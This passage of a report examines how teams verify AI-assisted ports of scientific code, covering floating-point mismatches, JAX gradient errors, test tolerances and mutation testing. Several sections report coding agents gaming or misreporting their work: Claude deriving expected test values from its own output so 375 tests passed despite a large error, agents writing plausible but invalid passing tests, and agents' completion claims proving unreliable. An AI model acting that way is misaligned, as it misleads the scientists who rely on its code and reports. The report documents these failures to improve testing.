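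Such differences often come from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding and that also affected the CESM test. In NVIDIA's example, which uses five significant decimal digits, x = 1.0008 and the exact value of x² − 1 is 0.00160064. The fused operation gives 0.0016006. With separate steps, the computer rounds x² from 1.00160064 to 1.0016 before subtracting 1, which gives 0.0016000. The fused result is more accurate, but a program that mixes the two methods will not match one that uses only one.

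The difference can even change a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a program has stored x² as 1.0016 and then computes x² minus that stored value. The result is exactly zero with separate steps and 0.00000064 with the fused operation, so a test for "greater than zero" fails on one machine and succeeds on the other.

Built-in functions such as `exp()` and `log()` are the other source. The floating-point standard fixes the results of addition and multiplication, but many libraries do not guarantee the closest possible result for an exponential, because that is hard to compute. In *Floating point results mismatch*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user SanBc ran into both sources. Switching off the fused operation removed the mismatch in one part of the program, but results from code with `sqrt()` and `exp()` still differed at about the twelfth decimal place.

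### A temperature at the edge

The CReSS kernel `bruntv.f90` computes a temperature with `exp()` and `log()`. If the temperature is at or below 233.16 kelvin, about −40 °C, the kernel applies a correction for latent heat, the heat that water absorbs or releases when it changes state.

At one grid point the CPU computed a temperature of 233.16002 and the GPU computed 233.16000. These are adjacent single-precision numbers, which are about 0.000015 apart near 233. The threshold has no exact single-precision representation, so the computer stores the closest number, about 233.1600037. The GPU's temperature was that same number, so it met the "at or below" condition and the GPU applied the correction. The CPU's temperature was the next number up, about 233.1600189, so the CPU skipped the correction.

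The two temperatures differ by about one part in 15 million, far less than the tolerance, but the outputs differ by the whole latent-heat term. Such a branch turns a rounding difference into a difference in physics. Neither machine's result is clearly right, because the true temperature may lie on either side of the branch's threshold.

A rough estimate shows that this is common. If 100 million temperatures are spread fairly evenly over a range of 100 degrees, about 15 will equal any particular single-precision number. So at almost every step of a large simulation, some points will be exactly at the threshold, and any of them can switch if the two machines round differently.

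The same thing happened in two more kernels, `siadjst.f90` and `swadjst.f90`, which adjust the cloud physics. Their conditions compare one computed quantity with another (`qi > dqi` and `qc > dqc`), and a tiny difference made the GPU take the other branch at one point.

*Lessons Learned on the Path to Guaranteeing the Error Bound* (Fallin and Burtscher, 2024) describes a similar case in data compression. The program sorts each value into a numbered bin and should produce the same file on a CPU and a GPU. For one input, the GPU's `log()` returned 88.5 and the CPU's returned 88.4999…, which can put the same value into different bins.

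### Cancellation and a reference value of zero

The fourth kernel, `disptke.f90`, combines `exp()`, `log()` and `sqrt()`. Some of its intermediate values differed by about 25 times the smallest possible step, which Hoshino and colleagues take as a sign that the two libraries compute a function differently. That is a relative difference of at most three parts in a million, which is within the tolerance, but the subtraction that follows pushed the result outside it.

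Subtracting nearly equal numbers cancels the leading digits they share and leaves the digits that carry the error. The paper gives no values for this kernel, but as an invented example, suppose the CPU subtracts 1.000000 from 1.000100 and gets 0.000100. The GPU's first number is 25 steps higher, about 1.000103, so it gets 0.000103. The inputs differed by 0.0003%, but the results differ by 3%. Subtracting b from a multiplies the relative error in a by about a / (a − b), which is 10,000 here.

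In the fifth kernel, `cloudcov.f90`, the error formula caused the alarm. At one point the CPU result was exactly zero, and the GPU result differed from it by 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. When the reference value is zero, the formula divides by 10⁻²⁰, so this tiny difference became an error of about 2 × 10¹², and any difference above 10⁻²⁵ fails. The *Translate tests* from NOAA-GFDL, a US government climate laboratory, avoid relying on one measure by setting limits on the absolute error, the relative error and the number of steps between the two values.

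### What the developers heard, and the error that got through

Hoshino and colleagues attribute none of the five discrepancies to a bug in the port or a flaw in the original code. Because the test had isolated each kernel, they could name the condition or formula involved and explain how a small difference had grown. They discussed the cases with the CReSS developers, who confirmed that the differences were acceptable for the typhoon case, but this approval does not cover other weather situations.

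Because the original code uses hard thresholds, a new compiler or mathematical library on an ordinary CPU could flip the same branches. A developer could make the switch at each threshold gradual, but that would change the physics, and the paper reports no such change.

The kernel tests missed an error in the port. When the agent wrote the small CPU program for one kernel, it left out a branch that did not run on the last call, the only one for which the team had saved data. The branch ran at an earlier step of the full simulation, so the fault appeared only after the team put the kernels back into CReSS. There, a compile-time switch for each kernel or group of kernels let developers turn GPU versions on and off to find the faulty one. The team restored the branch and tested the kernel again. Saving data from every call would have exposed the omission in the kernel tests, but the data for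 one time step already exceeds 400 gigabytes.

The final test on the full program is much looser than the kernel tests. It compares only the largest and smallest pressure disturbances on the grid with the developers' reference values, and allows a relative difference of 10⁻⁴. The GPU version differed by 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. An error in rainfall that hardly affected the pressure extremes within half an hour would pass. The 225 OpenMP regions that did not run in the typhoon case have no GPU version.

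### The price of exactness and of a tolerance

Requiring an exact match gave the GAMESS team a clear result from its 612 runs, provided that the comparison script worked. An early version of the script misread one format of timing line and reported failures in clean runs. The requirement also rules out any speedup that reorders arithmetic, including most of those a GPU offers.

Any sensible tolerance would have caught the one arithmetic error in GAMESS, which moved the energy by 24 hartrees, and Shen and colleagues report no error that only the exact comparison caught. Exact comparison is better at catching small errors. If a translator mistyped the acceleration of gravity as 9.80660 instead of 9.80665, a result proportional to it would change by five parts in a million and pass the CReSS test. In GAMESS, an error of that size in an energy would change the printed digits.

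The CReSS tolerance made a GPU port possible, but the team had to investigate five alarms that remained after the first round of repairs, all of them harmless. The kernel tests also missed the one fault that the paper describes in detail. A stricter limit would not have helped, because the tests never ran the missing branch. The GAMESS unit tests were exact but missed the packed-label error for the same reason. In both projects, running the full program revealed the errors that the small tests had missed.

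Teams can narrow the gap between the two standards. Dipankar and Schulthess (2025) describe a port of the core of ICON, an atmosphere model, to a Python-based language that runs on CPUs and GPUs. The developers switched off the fused multiply-add in both the old and new code, and most kernels then agreed bit for bit, though a few still differed even though the code was correct. Fallin and Burtscher went further and replaced the library's logarithm and power functions with their own simpler versions, which are less accurate but give identical results everywhere. Their program can tolerate the inaccuracy because it checks each value and stores the bad ones exactly. A weather model has no such check, and new functions would change the reference results that its users trust.

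Shen and colleagues want to use both standards in sequence. An exact comparison should first establish that the move to Fortran 2008 did not change the results. A later phase can reorder the arithmetic for GPUs and accept differences within a tolerance. If the results drift in that phase, the developers can look for the cause in the reordering rather than in the new Fortran.

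## A land-surface model and a cosmology solver rewritten in Python

The GAMESS and CReSS teams stayed within Fortran and only had to check their programs' results. Researchers who move a model to JAX, the Python library behind the second FESOM2 port, usually also want the gradients that JAX can compute. A gradient gives the change in a result for a small change in each input. A JAX port can compute every result correctly and still return wrong gradients, and comparing its results with the Fortran results will not reveal the error.

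### Why scientists want gradients

Land-surface models calculate how heat, water and carbon pass between the ground, plants and air. They contain parameters that nobody can measure everywhere, such as the maximum rate at which a leaf fixes carbon, and scientists adjust these until the model matches observations. Sampling methods need roughly 1,000 to 100,000 model runs for this. A search can instead use the gradient of the mismatch to adjust every parameter at once in the direction that reduces it.

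The simplest way to estimate a gradient is a finite difference. One runs the model with an input slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered, and divides the difference in the results by the difference in the input:

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Finite differences take two runs per parameter. JAX instead uses automatic differentiation, which records the elementary operations of a run and applies the chain rule to them backwards, from the result to the inputs. One backward pass gives the gradient for all the inputs. In the land model described below, a pass took about 4.4 times as much compute as an ordinary run, which is less than finite differences need for three or more parameters.

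### A correct square root with a wrong gradient

This program finds the square root of a, for a above 1, by repeatedly halving an interval. The function `where(c, p, q)` returns p if c is true and q otherwise.

```
lo, hi = 0.0, a
for step in range(50):
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    small = mid * mid < a
    lo = where(small, mid, lo)
    hi = where(small, hi, mid)
```

For a = 2, `mid` ends at 1.41421356…, within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the true root. The true gradient is 1/(2√a), or 0.3536, but automatic differentiation returns 0.7071, exactly twice as much.

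The error comes from treating each midpoint as a fixed fraction of a. The first is a/2, the second is 3a/4 and the third is 5a/8. The last is 0.7071 × a, so the chain rule gives a derivative of 0.7071. But the fraction itself depends on a, because the comparison `mid * mid < a` selects it. A comparison has no useful derivative, so the chain rule omits that dependence.

A finite-difference check shows the mistake. With h = 0.001, the program returns 1.414567 for a = 2.001 and 1.413860 for a = 1.999, which gives a derivative of about 0.3535.

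The repair is one extra line after the loop:

x = mid − (mid² − a) / (2 × mid)

Since mid² − a is almost zero, the value hardly changes. The wrong gradient of `mid` cancels out, and the gradient of the new line with respect to a is 1/(2 × mid), which is correct. The technique comes from the implicit function theorem, which gives the gradient of a solution from the equation it satisfies, however the solver found it.

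### CLM-ml in five phases

*Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* describes how a team at Columbia University had coding agents translate CLM-ml, a model of a plant canopy, into JAX. CLM-ml divides the air and leaves above one patch of ground into layers (46 in the tests) and calculates the light, temperature, wind and photosynthesis in each. It has about 19,000 lines of Fortran. The work had five phases:

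1. A program mapped which modules use which others. Agents that translate a single file tend to invent data types that other files define, so the team ordered the modules to have each one translated after everything it depends on. The largest problem was a 1,511-line file that draws on 40 other modules.
2. The team set up three files that every agent session reads: the project's rules, a checklist, and a log that includes failed attempts, so that later sessions don't repeat them.
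3. Agents wrote small Fortran programs that run individual routines of the original and save their inputs and outputs. These 26 programs cover 32 subroutines in 10 modules. The routines most entangled with the rest of the model could not run alone.
4. Agents translated each module, ran it on the saved inputs and repaired it until the results matched. A script restarted any agent that stopped before the checklist was complete.
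5. Agents assembled the whole column, compared it with the Fortran, and then checked and repaired its gradients.

Phase 4 required every output to agree with the Fortran to within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and a module passed when its root-mean-square error on inputs held back from the repair work was below 1%. The paper does not explain how these two criteria are related. Both are looser than the criterion for the FESOM2 port to JAX, where most kernels had to agree to about one part in 10¹⁵.

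Joining the modules revealed errors that the module tests had missed, mainly arrays of the wrong shape and indices that started at 0 on one side of a boundary and at 1 on the other. The final comparison covered May 2007 at a walnut orchard, in 1,488 half-hour steps. It was the only numerical check on the routines that could not run alone. The team concludes that the two models are numerically equivalent, but it presents the comparison in charts and gives no error figure for the full column in the text.

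### Forty-eight repairs for the gradients

The paper counts errors only for the gradient work, so it does not show how often the agents got the physics wrong. Between 1 April and 8 May 2026, the agents fixed 48 bugs over about 46 sessions, and people spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours on oversight. The agents fixed 81% of the bugs on the first attempt, and people had to restate the task for the rest.

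The most common bug, with 17 cases, was a gradient of NaN ("not a number"). JAX computes both branches of a `where` and, when calculating the gradient, multiplies the unused branch's contribution by zero. If the unused branch contains 1/x and x is zero, its gradient is infinite, and zero times infinity is NaN. The function's output is still correct because JAX selects the right branch for it. The agents put a lower limit of 10⁻³⁰ on quantities like x in more than 35 places.

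Nine bugs made a gradient zero or wrong without any such warning. In some cases the code had converted a JAX value into an ordinary Python number, which cuts the chain of recorded operations. In others, JAX had stored a parameter as a constant when it compiled a function, so later changes to the parameter had no effect. Two cases of this kind took three sessions and two failed repairs to diagnose.

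Three bugs came from iterative solvers like the square-root program. A backward pass through a loop multiplies the slopes of all its steps, and if most slopes are above 1, the product becomes very large. One gradient in the turbulence code reached 10¹⁴⁵. The team fixed these solvers with the same kind of extra step described above. Most of the remaining bugs affected speed, memory or the tests themselves.

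After the repairs, gradients had to match finite differences to within 1%. For four parameters and three outputs, all the errors were below 0.01%, and a later test with a different formula for the leaf pores gave the same result for seven of ten parameters. The other three have no effect in that configuration, so their gradients are zero. A break in the chain of derivatives also produces a zero gradient, so someone has to know which parameters should affect the outputs.

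The check has two other limits. The team tested gradients of leaf fluxes, not of the column totals that a climate scientist would normally use, because the test program added up the totals in a way that JAX cannot differentiate. The finite differences came from the JAX model, so if the port ignores a parameter, the gradient and the finite difference are both zero and agree. Finite differences of the original Fortran would reveal the omission.

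The team tested the gradients on a small problem, recovering three known parameter values from synthetic data for one time step. The search needed fewer than 50 evaluations, about an eighth as many as a method without gradients. The paper also highlights a 24-fold speed-up for 2,048 runs, but its timings of 54 milliseconds per Fortran run and 11.4 milliseconds per JAX run give a 4.7-fold speed-up.

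### When the finite difference has no answer

A finite difference is itself an approximation. In the square-root example, h = 1 gives 0.366 instead of 0.3536 because the curve bends, while an extremely small h leaves only rounding error. In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried eleven step sizes, from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁹ kelvin, and accepted a finite difference as a reference only if the results at three neighbouring step sizes agreed to within 1%.

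Their program is a JAX version of the full Community Land Model, of which CLM-ml is a canopy branch. They do not say that AI wrote it, but their gradient test is the most thorough of any land model so far. They tested how the temperature of the top soil layer after 50 hours depends on the initial temperatures of all the ground layers, using eight random directions at each of 15,277 places, for a total of 122,216 comparisons. In 34,741 of them (28%), the finite differences did not converge.

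Freezing soil is one reason finite differences do not always settle. Extra heat can warm a frozen layer from −2 °C to −1 °C, but at 0 °C it melts ice without changing the temperature. The gradient therefore jumps at the freezing point, and a finite difference that straddles that point mixes the values on either side. Finite differences settled in 89% of comparisons where the ground was free of snow and ice, but in only 62% elsewhere.

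Of the 87,475 comparisons that had a reference, 96% passed, and the median error was about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining discrepancies mainly to the finite differences. This is convincing for the tiny discrepancies but cannot explain all the failures. Among the non-zero references, 1.8% had the opposite sign to the JAX gradient, and in one comparison the relative error exceeded 10²⁴ per cent, so that gradient must be enormous.

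They also used the original model to set their tolerance for ordinary results, with a method adapted from the CESM ensemble test. They ran the Fortran version ten times with changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin to the initial soil temperature and measured how far each pair of runs drifted apart. Over five simulated years and 32 variables, the JAX version generally differed from the Fortran by less than the median difference between pairs of Fortran runs. During development, any mistake in the port pushed the difference well above that level.

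Some differences appeared only after a full simulated year, when the model updates certain yearly totals. A 31-day comparison like the one for CLM-ml could not have found them.

### The cosmology solver that Claude wrote

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), published by Anthropic in March, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Boltzmann solver in JAX over a few days. A Boltzmann solver follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe to predict the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its main prediction is the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the background's temperature variations at each angular scale on the sky. Cosmologists compare the predicted spectrum with measurements to determine quantities such as the amount of dark matter.

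Cosmologists had wanted a solver that also computes gradients for years. *JAX-COSMO* (2023) called the lack of one the main barrier to a fully differentiable cosmology library and judged that writing one would take a great deal of work. *DISCO-DJ I* (2023) presented such a solver, and its developers checked its spectra against the two standard programs, CLASS and CAMB, and its gradients against finite differences. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic with only a general knowledge of the field, wanted to see whether an agent could get further with little guidance.

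The reference was CLASS, which is written in C. Claude could read its source and had to build tests against it and run them continually. The project was a reimplementation, and the FESOM2 rule of literal translation did not apply. The new solver had to reproduce the final spectra of CLASS but could use other numerical methods. That freedom was useful because a program that JAX can differentiate and run on a GPU needs a different structure. It also makes mismatches harder to interpret, because a difference in the third digit may come from a bug or from a different method for solving the equations.

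The parts of a Boltzmann solver also depend closely on one another, so a small error in calculating recombination, when electrons and nuclei first formed atoms, shifts every result calculated after it. Mishra-Sharma therefore recommends using a single agent to trace a discrepancy back through the chain by comparing intermediate results with the reference.

Claude made several mistakes on the way:

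- For a while it tested the solver with only one set of cosmological parameters. A formula with the standard matter density typed in as a constant would pass such a test and be wrong for every other universe.
- It tripped over gauge conventions. In general relativity, one can describe the same universe in different coordinate systems, called gauges, and intermediate quantities differ between them. A formula from one gauge gives wrong results with quantities from another.
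- It spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

The post does not trace each error to a particular test. Claude worked towards matching CLASS's results, and Mishra-Sharma followed its progress through the saved versions of the code.

The target was 0.1% agreement with CLASS over the whole parameter range. The solver reached "sub-percent" agreement in its main outputs, but Mishra-Sharma writes that it is not ready for production use because it doesn't match CLASS well enough in every regime. The post reports no check of the gradients, which were the reason for using JAX. *DISCO-DJ I* had included a gradient check. *ABCMB* (2026), another differentiable solver, reports accuracy comparable to CLASS over a wide range of parameters.

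Mishra-Sharma later worked on a harder case, in which no open program existed to serve as a reference. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a program that Claude wrote from published papers to model small distortions in the colour spectrum of the same afterglow. At one point the code suppressed one source of photons by a factor of about 10¹¹ and still passed 375 tests, because Claude had taken the expected values from the program's own output. The physicists found the error by comparing a result with a published one. A tester who has CLASS can always get expected values from outside the new program.

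### What a tolerance of 0.1% means

Mishra-Sharma chose 0.1% because CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about that level. The reasoning is attractive because cosmologists accept results from either program, so they should also accept a third that differs from CLASS no more than CAMB does.

However, how closely two programs agree depends on their numerical settings. *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) III* (Lesgourgues, 2011) compared CLASS with CAMB. With CAMB settings that cosmologists often used for precise work, the temperature spectra differed by 0.7% at the largest angular scales and 0.1% at small ones, and raising CAMB's accuracy options no longer helped. The cause was two numbers fixed in CAMB's source code. One of them, the number of time points used to describe the falling density of free electrons, had to rise from 10,000 to about 100,000. With both numbers changed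 and all accuracy settings at the extreme, the programs agreed to 0.01%, though each run would have taken a day or two on one processor.

Most of the original difference was therefore numerical error that more computation could remove. A port can still meet the 0.1% target with an error ten times that of CLASS at its most accurate, which CLASS's developers would consider wrong.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the data. Lesgourgues judged errors by how much they change χ², the usual measure of misfit between theory and data. Moving one parameter by one standard error changes χ² by about 1. For the Planck satellite, he found that an error of 0.1 to 0.2% in the spectrum has about the same effect.

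A rough calculation shows why such small errors count. The sky offers 2ℓ + 1 independent patterns at the angular scale numbered ℓ, so the relative uncertainty of the measured power there is at best √(2 / ((2ℓ + 1)f)), where f is the usable fraction of the sky. If a program is wrong by the same fraction ε at every scale up to L, the errors add up to

Δχ² ≈ f ε² L² / 2.

With f = 0.8 and L = 2,000, the formula gives a Δχ² of 1.6 for an error of 0.1%, 40 for 0.5% and 160 for 1%. A fit can absorb part of a uniform error, and the formula ignores instrument noise. Even so, a "sub-percent" error can be harmless or large enough to make a program useless for this purpose. The established programs have the same problem if people run them carelessly. Lesgourgues found a Δχ² of 368 with CAMB's 2011 default settings.

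The size of the disagreement also varies with the cosmological model and the scale. *Accelerating Large-Scale-Structure data analyses by emulating Boltzmann solvers and Lagrangian Perturbation Theory* (2021) found that the two programs' predictions for the clustering of matter agreed to about 0.1% in simple models but only to 0.5% with massive neutrinos. With one approximation in CLASS switched off, the difference reached 1% at very small scales. A single tolerance of 0.1% would be too strict for some of these outputs and too loose for others.

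The scales at which two codes differ also matter. *Relieving tensions related to the lensing of CMB temperature power spectra* (2015) compared the temperature spectra and found agreement to better than 1% throughout. But CLASS was slightly lower at the small scales that determine how strongly the gravity of matter has blurred the CMB pattern. According to the paper, that difference alone should lead CLASS to give a higher value for this parameter.

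The method of Yuan and colleagues avoids these problems because it needs only one trusted program, but it suits only a faithful port. Even a correct reimplementation with different numerical methods would differ from CLASS by far more than rounding error. For such a program, the better tolerance is the largest error that does not change the conclusions drawn from the data, with error measured against a reference run at its highest accuracy.

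A tolerance of this kind does not cover mistakes that the two trusted programs share. CLASS and CAMB had independent authors, but in 2011 both used the same recombination module, RECFAST, which the CLASS developers had translated from Fortran into C. Lesgourgues warned that his 0.01% figure held only for a given recombination history. *Fast and accurate CMB computations in non-flat FLRW universes* (2013) later reported good agreement between RECFAST and two other recombination codes, which is reassuring. But a new solver that takes its recombination equations from CLASS also takes any errors in them, and it would still match both programs.

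## Tests that pass when the code is wrong: reservoir and genomics software

A port can pass all its tests and still contain mistakes that the tests don't reach, as happened with the small tests in GAMESS and CReSS. To find out, a team has to check whether its tests can catch mistakes, and few teams do.

### A reservoir simulator with no tests

Reservoir simulators calculate how oil, gas and water move through underground rock. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) is the French AI company's own account of moving part of one from Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The simulator has 300,000 lines, and the first stage covered 40,000 of them. It had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

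Mistral built a comparison harness before it migrated anything. Agents added routines to the Fortran program that save its internal state at chosen points in a run. A test framework loads a saved state into the C++ program, runs the migrated module and compares the result with the Fortran value. The values had to be numerically equal, both in the final results and at intermediate points that the client's reservoir engineers had marked as critical.

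The intermediate points are the best part of this design, because people who know the physics chose them and an error goes undetected only if it cancels out before the next point. But the comparison covers only the saved runs. Mistral doesn't publish a tolerance, a list of errors or how many of the 40,000 lines those runs executed. The new program also had to work with PETSc, a library of numerical solvers. Changing solvers normally changes the last digits of the results, so "numerical equality" probably allowed small differences.

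A small example in the post shows how much a test depends on its inputs. The Fortran routine calculates gas density from a table, using the same row, `IV`, for every grid cell. That row number is set elsewhere in the program. The C++ version looks up the row for each cell's own pressure, so the two versions generally agree only in cells whose pressure belongs to row `IV`. Mistral probably simplified the code for its readers, so the real program may not contain this difference. Still, a test like the one in the post, which compares a single saved density (42.71834), could easily miss it.

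The failures that Mistral reports were not numerical. In the first attempt, one agent per subroutine translated the code over a week without supervision. The result worked, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax, with the old shared memory blocks and `GOTO` jumps intact. The FESOM2 team would have welcomed such a literal port as a first step, but the client wanted modern code. In the second attempt, a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer agent worked on each module. The code improved, but the agents got stuck on bugs that nobody was there to resolve. In the third attempt, which succeeded, a person ran the agents module by module, a reservoir engineer approved each module's design, and people reviewed the code before merging it.

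Restructuring makes the harness more important because, as Mistral points out, a reviewer cannot compare the C++ and the Fortran side by side once the two no longer match line by line.

### Does the benchmark reach the file?

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* describes a coverage probe that tests whether a benchmark depends on a translated file, a question Mistral's account leaves open. The probe alters the file and checks whether the benchmark result changes. The researchers, from Argonne, Fermilab and the Japanese institute RIKEN, applied it to MCFM, a Fortran program that predicts the results of particle collisions. Each translated file has an interface that lets the remaining Fortran call it, so the complete program still runs after every step.

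The paper reports fourteen runs of the same translation task, with different models and ways of organising the agents. Each run started with the same 445 candidate files and finished between 3 and 16 of them, at most 3.6%. All the finished files came from the same three parts of the program. The paper doesn't report how many files stayed "translated but not verified", although that number would show how much of the translation the benchmarks can check.

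One file shows why the tag is necessary. MCFM defines four constants that name levels of numerical precision, from single to quadruple, and more than 200 Fortran files use them. In Fortran these constants are integers used as labels in declarations. C++ has no such labels, so a useful translation has to define four floating-point types. Two of the three runs with the model Opus 5 did so, and none of the three with GPT-5.6 Sol did. The other four runs defined plain integers, three with the sizes in bytes (4, 8, 10 and 16) and one with the requested number of decimal digits (6, 15, 18 and 33).

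All six versions passed the full benchmark suite because the rest of the new C++ named its types directly and never used the constants. Replacing the 8 with any other number would not have changed the results. The fault would matter only if a later file relied on the constants. The researchers found it by reading the code, and they counted the file as finished only in the runs that had defined real types.

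### Planting defects

The probe shows whether a file affects the result at all. Mutation testing gives more detail by planting one small defect at a time, such as a `<` in place of a `>` or a constant that is off by one, and rerunning the tests. The share of planted defects that make a test fail measures how much the tests can detect.

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a modernization plugin for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, with declared tolerances for floating-point results. The plugin then generates further edge cases and plants defects to check that the tests catch them. Its verdicts are PROVEN, PARTLY PROVEN and NOT PROVEN. Even a PROVEN verdict rests on tests and is weaker than an equivalence proof. Claude chooses the extra inputs and the defects, so a person still has to judge whether they are reasonable.

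Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Only one system's check had been tested on programs known to be wrong. Hassnain could run the released C and Rust for eleven of the systems, and found 160 defects in their translations. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect.

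One of the accepted programs should calculate the hexagonal number n(2n − 1). The Rust version adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3, the C program returns 15 and the Rust program returns 9. The system had run a model checker, a tool that examines all inputs within a range, and recorded a pass. But the checker's range contained only 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree. Worse, the test harness ran the Rust program only on the fixed value 12 and prevented the checker from ever reaching the comparison.

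Hassnain also planted defects to measure how many his own tests would catch. The tests caught 91% in one system but only 20% in another, a set of rewritten Unix utilities. In the utilities, they missed 935 defects that he could not show to be harmless. Of these, 619 were in code that his inputs never ran. The other 316, about a third, were in code that did run, but the outputs still matched, so measuring coverage alone would not have revealed them.

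Scientific kernels, like general-purpose programs, can pass their tests after being translated incorrectly. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, used fine-tuned language models to translate GPU programs from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to OpenMP. One program simulates neurons, which cannot fire again for a short time after firing. The translation left out the line that counts down this pause, but it compiled, ran and matched the original on three sets of inputs that the original developers had supplied. The longest of these covers 50 steps of 0.1 time units, perhaps too short for the pause to matter. Ludwig and colleagues automatically generate many different inputs because errors like this one show up only for some of them.

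### What 99.8% agreement left out

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026), a field report by OpenAI and academic co-authors, describes eight projects, mostly in genomics, in which scientists used coding agents on research software. The people who did the work wrote the accounts afterwards, so the eight projects are not a representative sample, but the accounts are frank about errors.

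The largest translation replaced STAR, a program that finds where in a genome each read, or short piece of RNA sequence, comes from. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many laboratories depend on it, but nobody actively maintains it. The Rust version, rustar-aligner, now belongs to scverse, a community that maintains open-source biology software. On 10,000 yeast reads, it agreed with STAR 99.815% of the time for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads.

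Both figures leave out ties, as scverse's *STAR compatibility* explains. A read from a repeated stretch of the genome can fit several places equally well. The two programs list the same places but use different random-number generators to pick the main one. For single reads, the raw agreement on position was 96.5%, with 313 disagreements, and scverse verified that 299 of them were ties. Without the ties, 8,611 of 8,627 reads matched. That leaves 16 mismatches, but subtracting the ties from the disagreements gives 14. The page does not explain each one.

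The page describes some other differences. For one read, both programs found the same place but put an inserted base eight positions apart in a run of identical bases. In four paired alignments, the Rust program found a better match than STAR, and in one of them it had no mismatches where STAR had six. Under the FESOM2 rule these would count as bugs in the port, but scverse decided to keep them. The page's count for paired reads, 16,284 of 16,306, is 99.865%, the figure it lists for an earlier version.

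The score covered five fields of the output: the position, the pattern of matches and gaps, the confidence score, the number of places found and a flag for proper pairs. Errors elsewhere did not lower it. When the team tried the program inside a standard RNA analysis pipeline, three more turned up:

- The counts of unmapped reads were in the wrong categories.
- The quality scores of the bases were 33 too high, which doubled the reported average. Sequencing machines usually deliver these scores as text characters with 33 added, and the output format requires the plain number.
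- Some information about paired reads was missing, which degraded the estimates of gene activity that another program makes from the output.

Ten thousand reads from one species are also a small test. An error that affects one read in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in such a sample. In a human dataset of 186 million reads, like the one used in another of the eight projects, it would affect about 3,700 reads.

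Getting past 90% agreement was hard because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one made the score worse, so the agent undid the fix. The team solved this by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR and follow single reads through both programs until the programs diverged. One bug was a `>=` where STAR has `>`, which matters only when two values are equal. The agent had also copied logic from parts of STAR that are switched off for short reads. When it edited those parts of STAR and the output didn't change, it had to look elsewhere. This applies the principle of the MCFM probe to the original program.

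### Right averages from a wrong sampler

Another of the eight projects was a Rust version of bayesm, an R package that economists and marketing researchers use to model consumer choices. Its programs are samplers, which draw thousands of random values from the probability distribution of the unknown quantities, given the data. Two correct samplers produce different draws, so the team compared averages. It divided the gap between the two programs' averages by the standard deviation of the original's results and counted anything above 0.25 as a failure.

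GPT-5.2's basic translation met this criterion. The agents then added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that the original package does not offer. Their implementation contained two errors that the comparison of averages did not catch in the team's main test model.

The first bug was a function that returned one divided by the variance where the method needs the variance. The sampler then took small steps for widely spread quantities and large steps for narrow ones. In the main test model, all the quantities have roughly the same spread, so a single adjustment of the step size compensated for the error and the test passed. In a second model, one quantity was about nine times as spread out as the others, and the sampler failed standard convergence checks.

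The other error was in the calculation of the sampler's path, and simulation-based calibration exposed it. This test needs no reference program:

1. Draw a "true" value from the model's prior, the distribution it assumes before seeing any data.
2. Simulate data with that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.

Over many repetitions (the team used 500 to 1,000 per model in its final check), a correct sampler puts the true value at every rank equally often. The ranks were lopsided for one covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary between people. The earlier comparison had covered only average preferences.

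Calibration is also more sensitive than the tolerance. Suppose all draws are too high by 0.2 standard deviations, within the 0.25 limit. For a bell-shaped distribution, the true value's average rank then falls from 50% to about 44%. Over 1,000 repetitions, that average varies by chance by only about 0.9 percentage points, so the error would be obvious.

However, the test checks only whether the sampler is right for the model in the code, so it can miss an error in the model itself. The team's other extension had this type of defect. It was a rewrite of HART, an add-on that uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics. To avoid fitting noise, HART shrinks the trees' effects towards zero, adjusting the strength of the shrinkage to each coefficient's scale. The rewrite used one fixed constant for all coefficients. If a calibration test had simulated its data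 with the same constant, the ranks would have looked fine.

On the example from HART's documentation, the rewrite's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but correlation ignores scale and would be the same if every prediction were halved. The comparison of averages was more useful here, as it found 11 of the 14 coefficients outside the tolerance. The original explained 21.4% of the variation between people. The rewrite explained 6.3%, 15.2% or 27.2%, depending on the constant, and no single value of the constant could suit every coefficient. The team restored the original rule.

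### Who says that the work is finished

Li and colleagues conclude that agents' assessments of their own work "did not provide reliable evidence of completion". In seven of the eight projects, people decided whether the result was good enough. The MCFM team reached a similar view and counted finished files from the version history, because the agents' checklists also included files they had edited only to update the build.

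Agents often write the tests as well as the code. James Ferguson used an agent to write svb, a library that compresses the raw signal from DNA sequencers. The agent repeatedly tried simplified, incorrect methods and wrote plausible but invalid tests that passed. He caught the mistakes by reading the code at every step.

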